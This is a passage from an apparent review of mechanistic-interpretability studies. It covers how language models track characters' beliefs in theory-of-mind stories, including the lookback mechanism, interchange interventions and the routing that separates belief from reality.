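The columns headed "right both times" give a lower bound, as a share of the stories the model originally answered correctly. If $A_o$ and $A_r$ are the accuracies on the original and rewritten stories, the bound is

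$$\frac{A_o + A_r - 1}{A_o}$$

or zero if this is negative. A model that is right on 89.1 per cent of the originals and 81.2 per cent of the rewrites must be right on both versions at least 70.4 per cent of the time, which is 79 per cent of 89.1. In each of those cases the answer changed as it should when the decisive words changed.

This supports the claim that the model trained by reinforcement learning depends on the decisive words, and more reliably than the other models do. But the model with supervised fine-tuning must also have followed the change in at least 59 per cent of the OpenToM stories it had answered correctly. If its attention usually misses the decisive sentences, as the published map suggests, the map is a poor guide to what the model uses. A direct test would compare attention coverage in stories where a model followed the rewrite with coverage in stories where it did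 not. Zhong and colleagues report neither that comparison nor a control that changes an equally prominent but irrelevant word.

The rewrites also do not show how the information reaches the answer. Once the model has written its reasoning, it can take the answer from that reasoning without returning to the story. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answers from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the original model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent. The reasoning therefore contains much of what the answer requires, and attention weight on the story during the final answer may add little.

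### Lookbacks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used interventions to trace how a language model answers such questions. Most of their experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character could not know.

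Researchers have found a pattern they call a *lookback* in models that read stories about people. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the *address*, is stored next to content the model may need later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model will need that content. When the model attends from that token, the pointer determines the query, the address determines the key, and the value carries the payload. Because the two copies match, the model puts a high attention weight on the token that holds the payload.

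The reference information here is an *ordering label*, which marks a character, container or drink as the first or second of its type in the story. For a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, the steps are as follows.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for "Carla" and "cup" contain the labels "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector for "coffee" contains copies of these two labels, which are the address, and the label "second drink", which is the payload.
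3. The question mentions Carla and the cup. By layer 34, copies of their labels have reached the final token, where they form the pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches the label "second drink". The final token holds this label from layer 34 to layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the label serves as a new pointer. It matches the same label at "coffee", and this time attention fetches the word itself.

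The evidence comes from interchange interventions, which, as described earlier, swap internal states between two runs. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories and repeated the swap at every layer. In the most informative experiment, the second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with something else, so the correct answer for Carla's cup is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's vector from the run on this second story into the run on the original story, where the correct answer is "coffee".

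If the copied vector contains the word "tea", the answer should become "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which isn't the correct answer in either run. Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) calls retrieval by position the prevailing view of how language models look up such facts, and proposes two alternatives. In one, the model finds the group that contains the queried item, here the cup, and returns whatever belongs with it. The answer would then have stayed "coffee". In the other, the model holds a pointer to the answer word, which fails if that word is missing from the new story, as "tea" is here. Neither would produce "beer", so retrieval by position best explains these experiments,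 though models may rely on the alternatives in longer stories, and other models may rely on them too.

Both reads go from the final token to the same word, so each would appear on a heat map as a high weight on "coffee", even though the earlier read returns only a label and the later one returns the drink. An analyst who saw the earlier peak and concluded that the model had retrieved "coffee" would be almost 20 layers too early, and could not detect the mistake from the weights. A map of the last layer, such as the one Zhong and colleagues plotted, may come too late to show the retrieval. In Llama-3-70B, the answer has already reached the final token by layer 56, well before the last layer, layer 80. Zhong and colleagues used a smaller model from a different family, but Prakash and colleagues found the same sequence of steps in a 14-billion-parameter model from that family.

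Another of their experiments shows that changing information a model uses can still leave its answer unchanged. When they swapped the ordering labels at the characters and containers and let the model recompute everything else, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the swap changed both the address and the pointer and they still matched. The answer switched to the other drink only when the researchers also held the drinks' vectors fixed, so that only the pointer changed. Similarly, if an observer's queries and keys both draw on the same vector, changing that vector could leave the output unchanged even though the observer depends on it.

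Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the correct answer about what Bob thinks is in the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Replacing the vectors of this sentence changed the model's answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced. Prakash and colleagues interpret this as another lookback, in which changing only the pointer or only the address stops the two from matching. They could not establish what information this lookback retrieves, although blocking attention between sentences suggests that it is the ordering label of the character being observed.

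The stories are very simple, and the experiments include only those that the model answered correctly. Characters may lack information but never hold false beliefs, so the correct answer is always the true contents or "unknown". A model could answer the stories without a visibility sentence just by remembering who filled which container. Prakash and colleagues also ran some of the tests on BigToM, a dataset that includes false beliefs. They found the label at the final token in layers 33 to 51 and the word after layer 59, but the model stored the information in different directions of the vectors. None of the models they tried could reliably answer questions about stories with three characters that specified who saw whom.

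### Separating belief from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They also wrote stories in which Anna and Ben each paint a cup and Carol sees only one of them do it. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about Carol's belief in 99 per cent of 200 cases. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what never changed the answer. The model therefore depends on what a character saw only when it has to infer the belief.

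Steele and colleagues then looked for the part of the internal state that controls the colour in the answer. They trained a search to find a few directions that changed the answer about Anna's belief when swapped between two runs. The same swap had 87 to 95 per cent of its full effect on the answer about reality, depending on the model. This part stores a colour without determining whether the model uses it as a belief or as a fact.

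A different set of directions, at the end of the question, determines that choice. Steele and colleagues took these directions from a text about someone's belief about another object in another colour, and inserted them into a question that the model normally answers with the true colour. The answer changed to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to the colour from the other text.

A high weight on "blue" therefore would not show whether the model is answering about Anna or about the cup. Which of the two it is answering about might still affect the weights, for instance by directing attention to one colour word instead of the other. Steele and colleagues changed the vectors at the question and not the queries and keys computed from them, so their experiment does not show whether this happens.

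Directions found by such a search can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use them. Removing the directions from ordinary runs, with nothing swapped in, tests whether it does. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced accuracy from 95.6 per cent to zero on questions about belief and from 100 to 2.2 per cent on questions about reality, while removing random directions had almost no effect.
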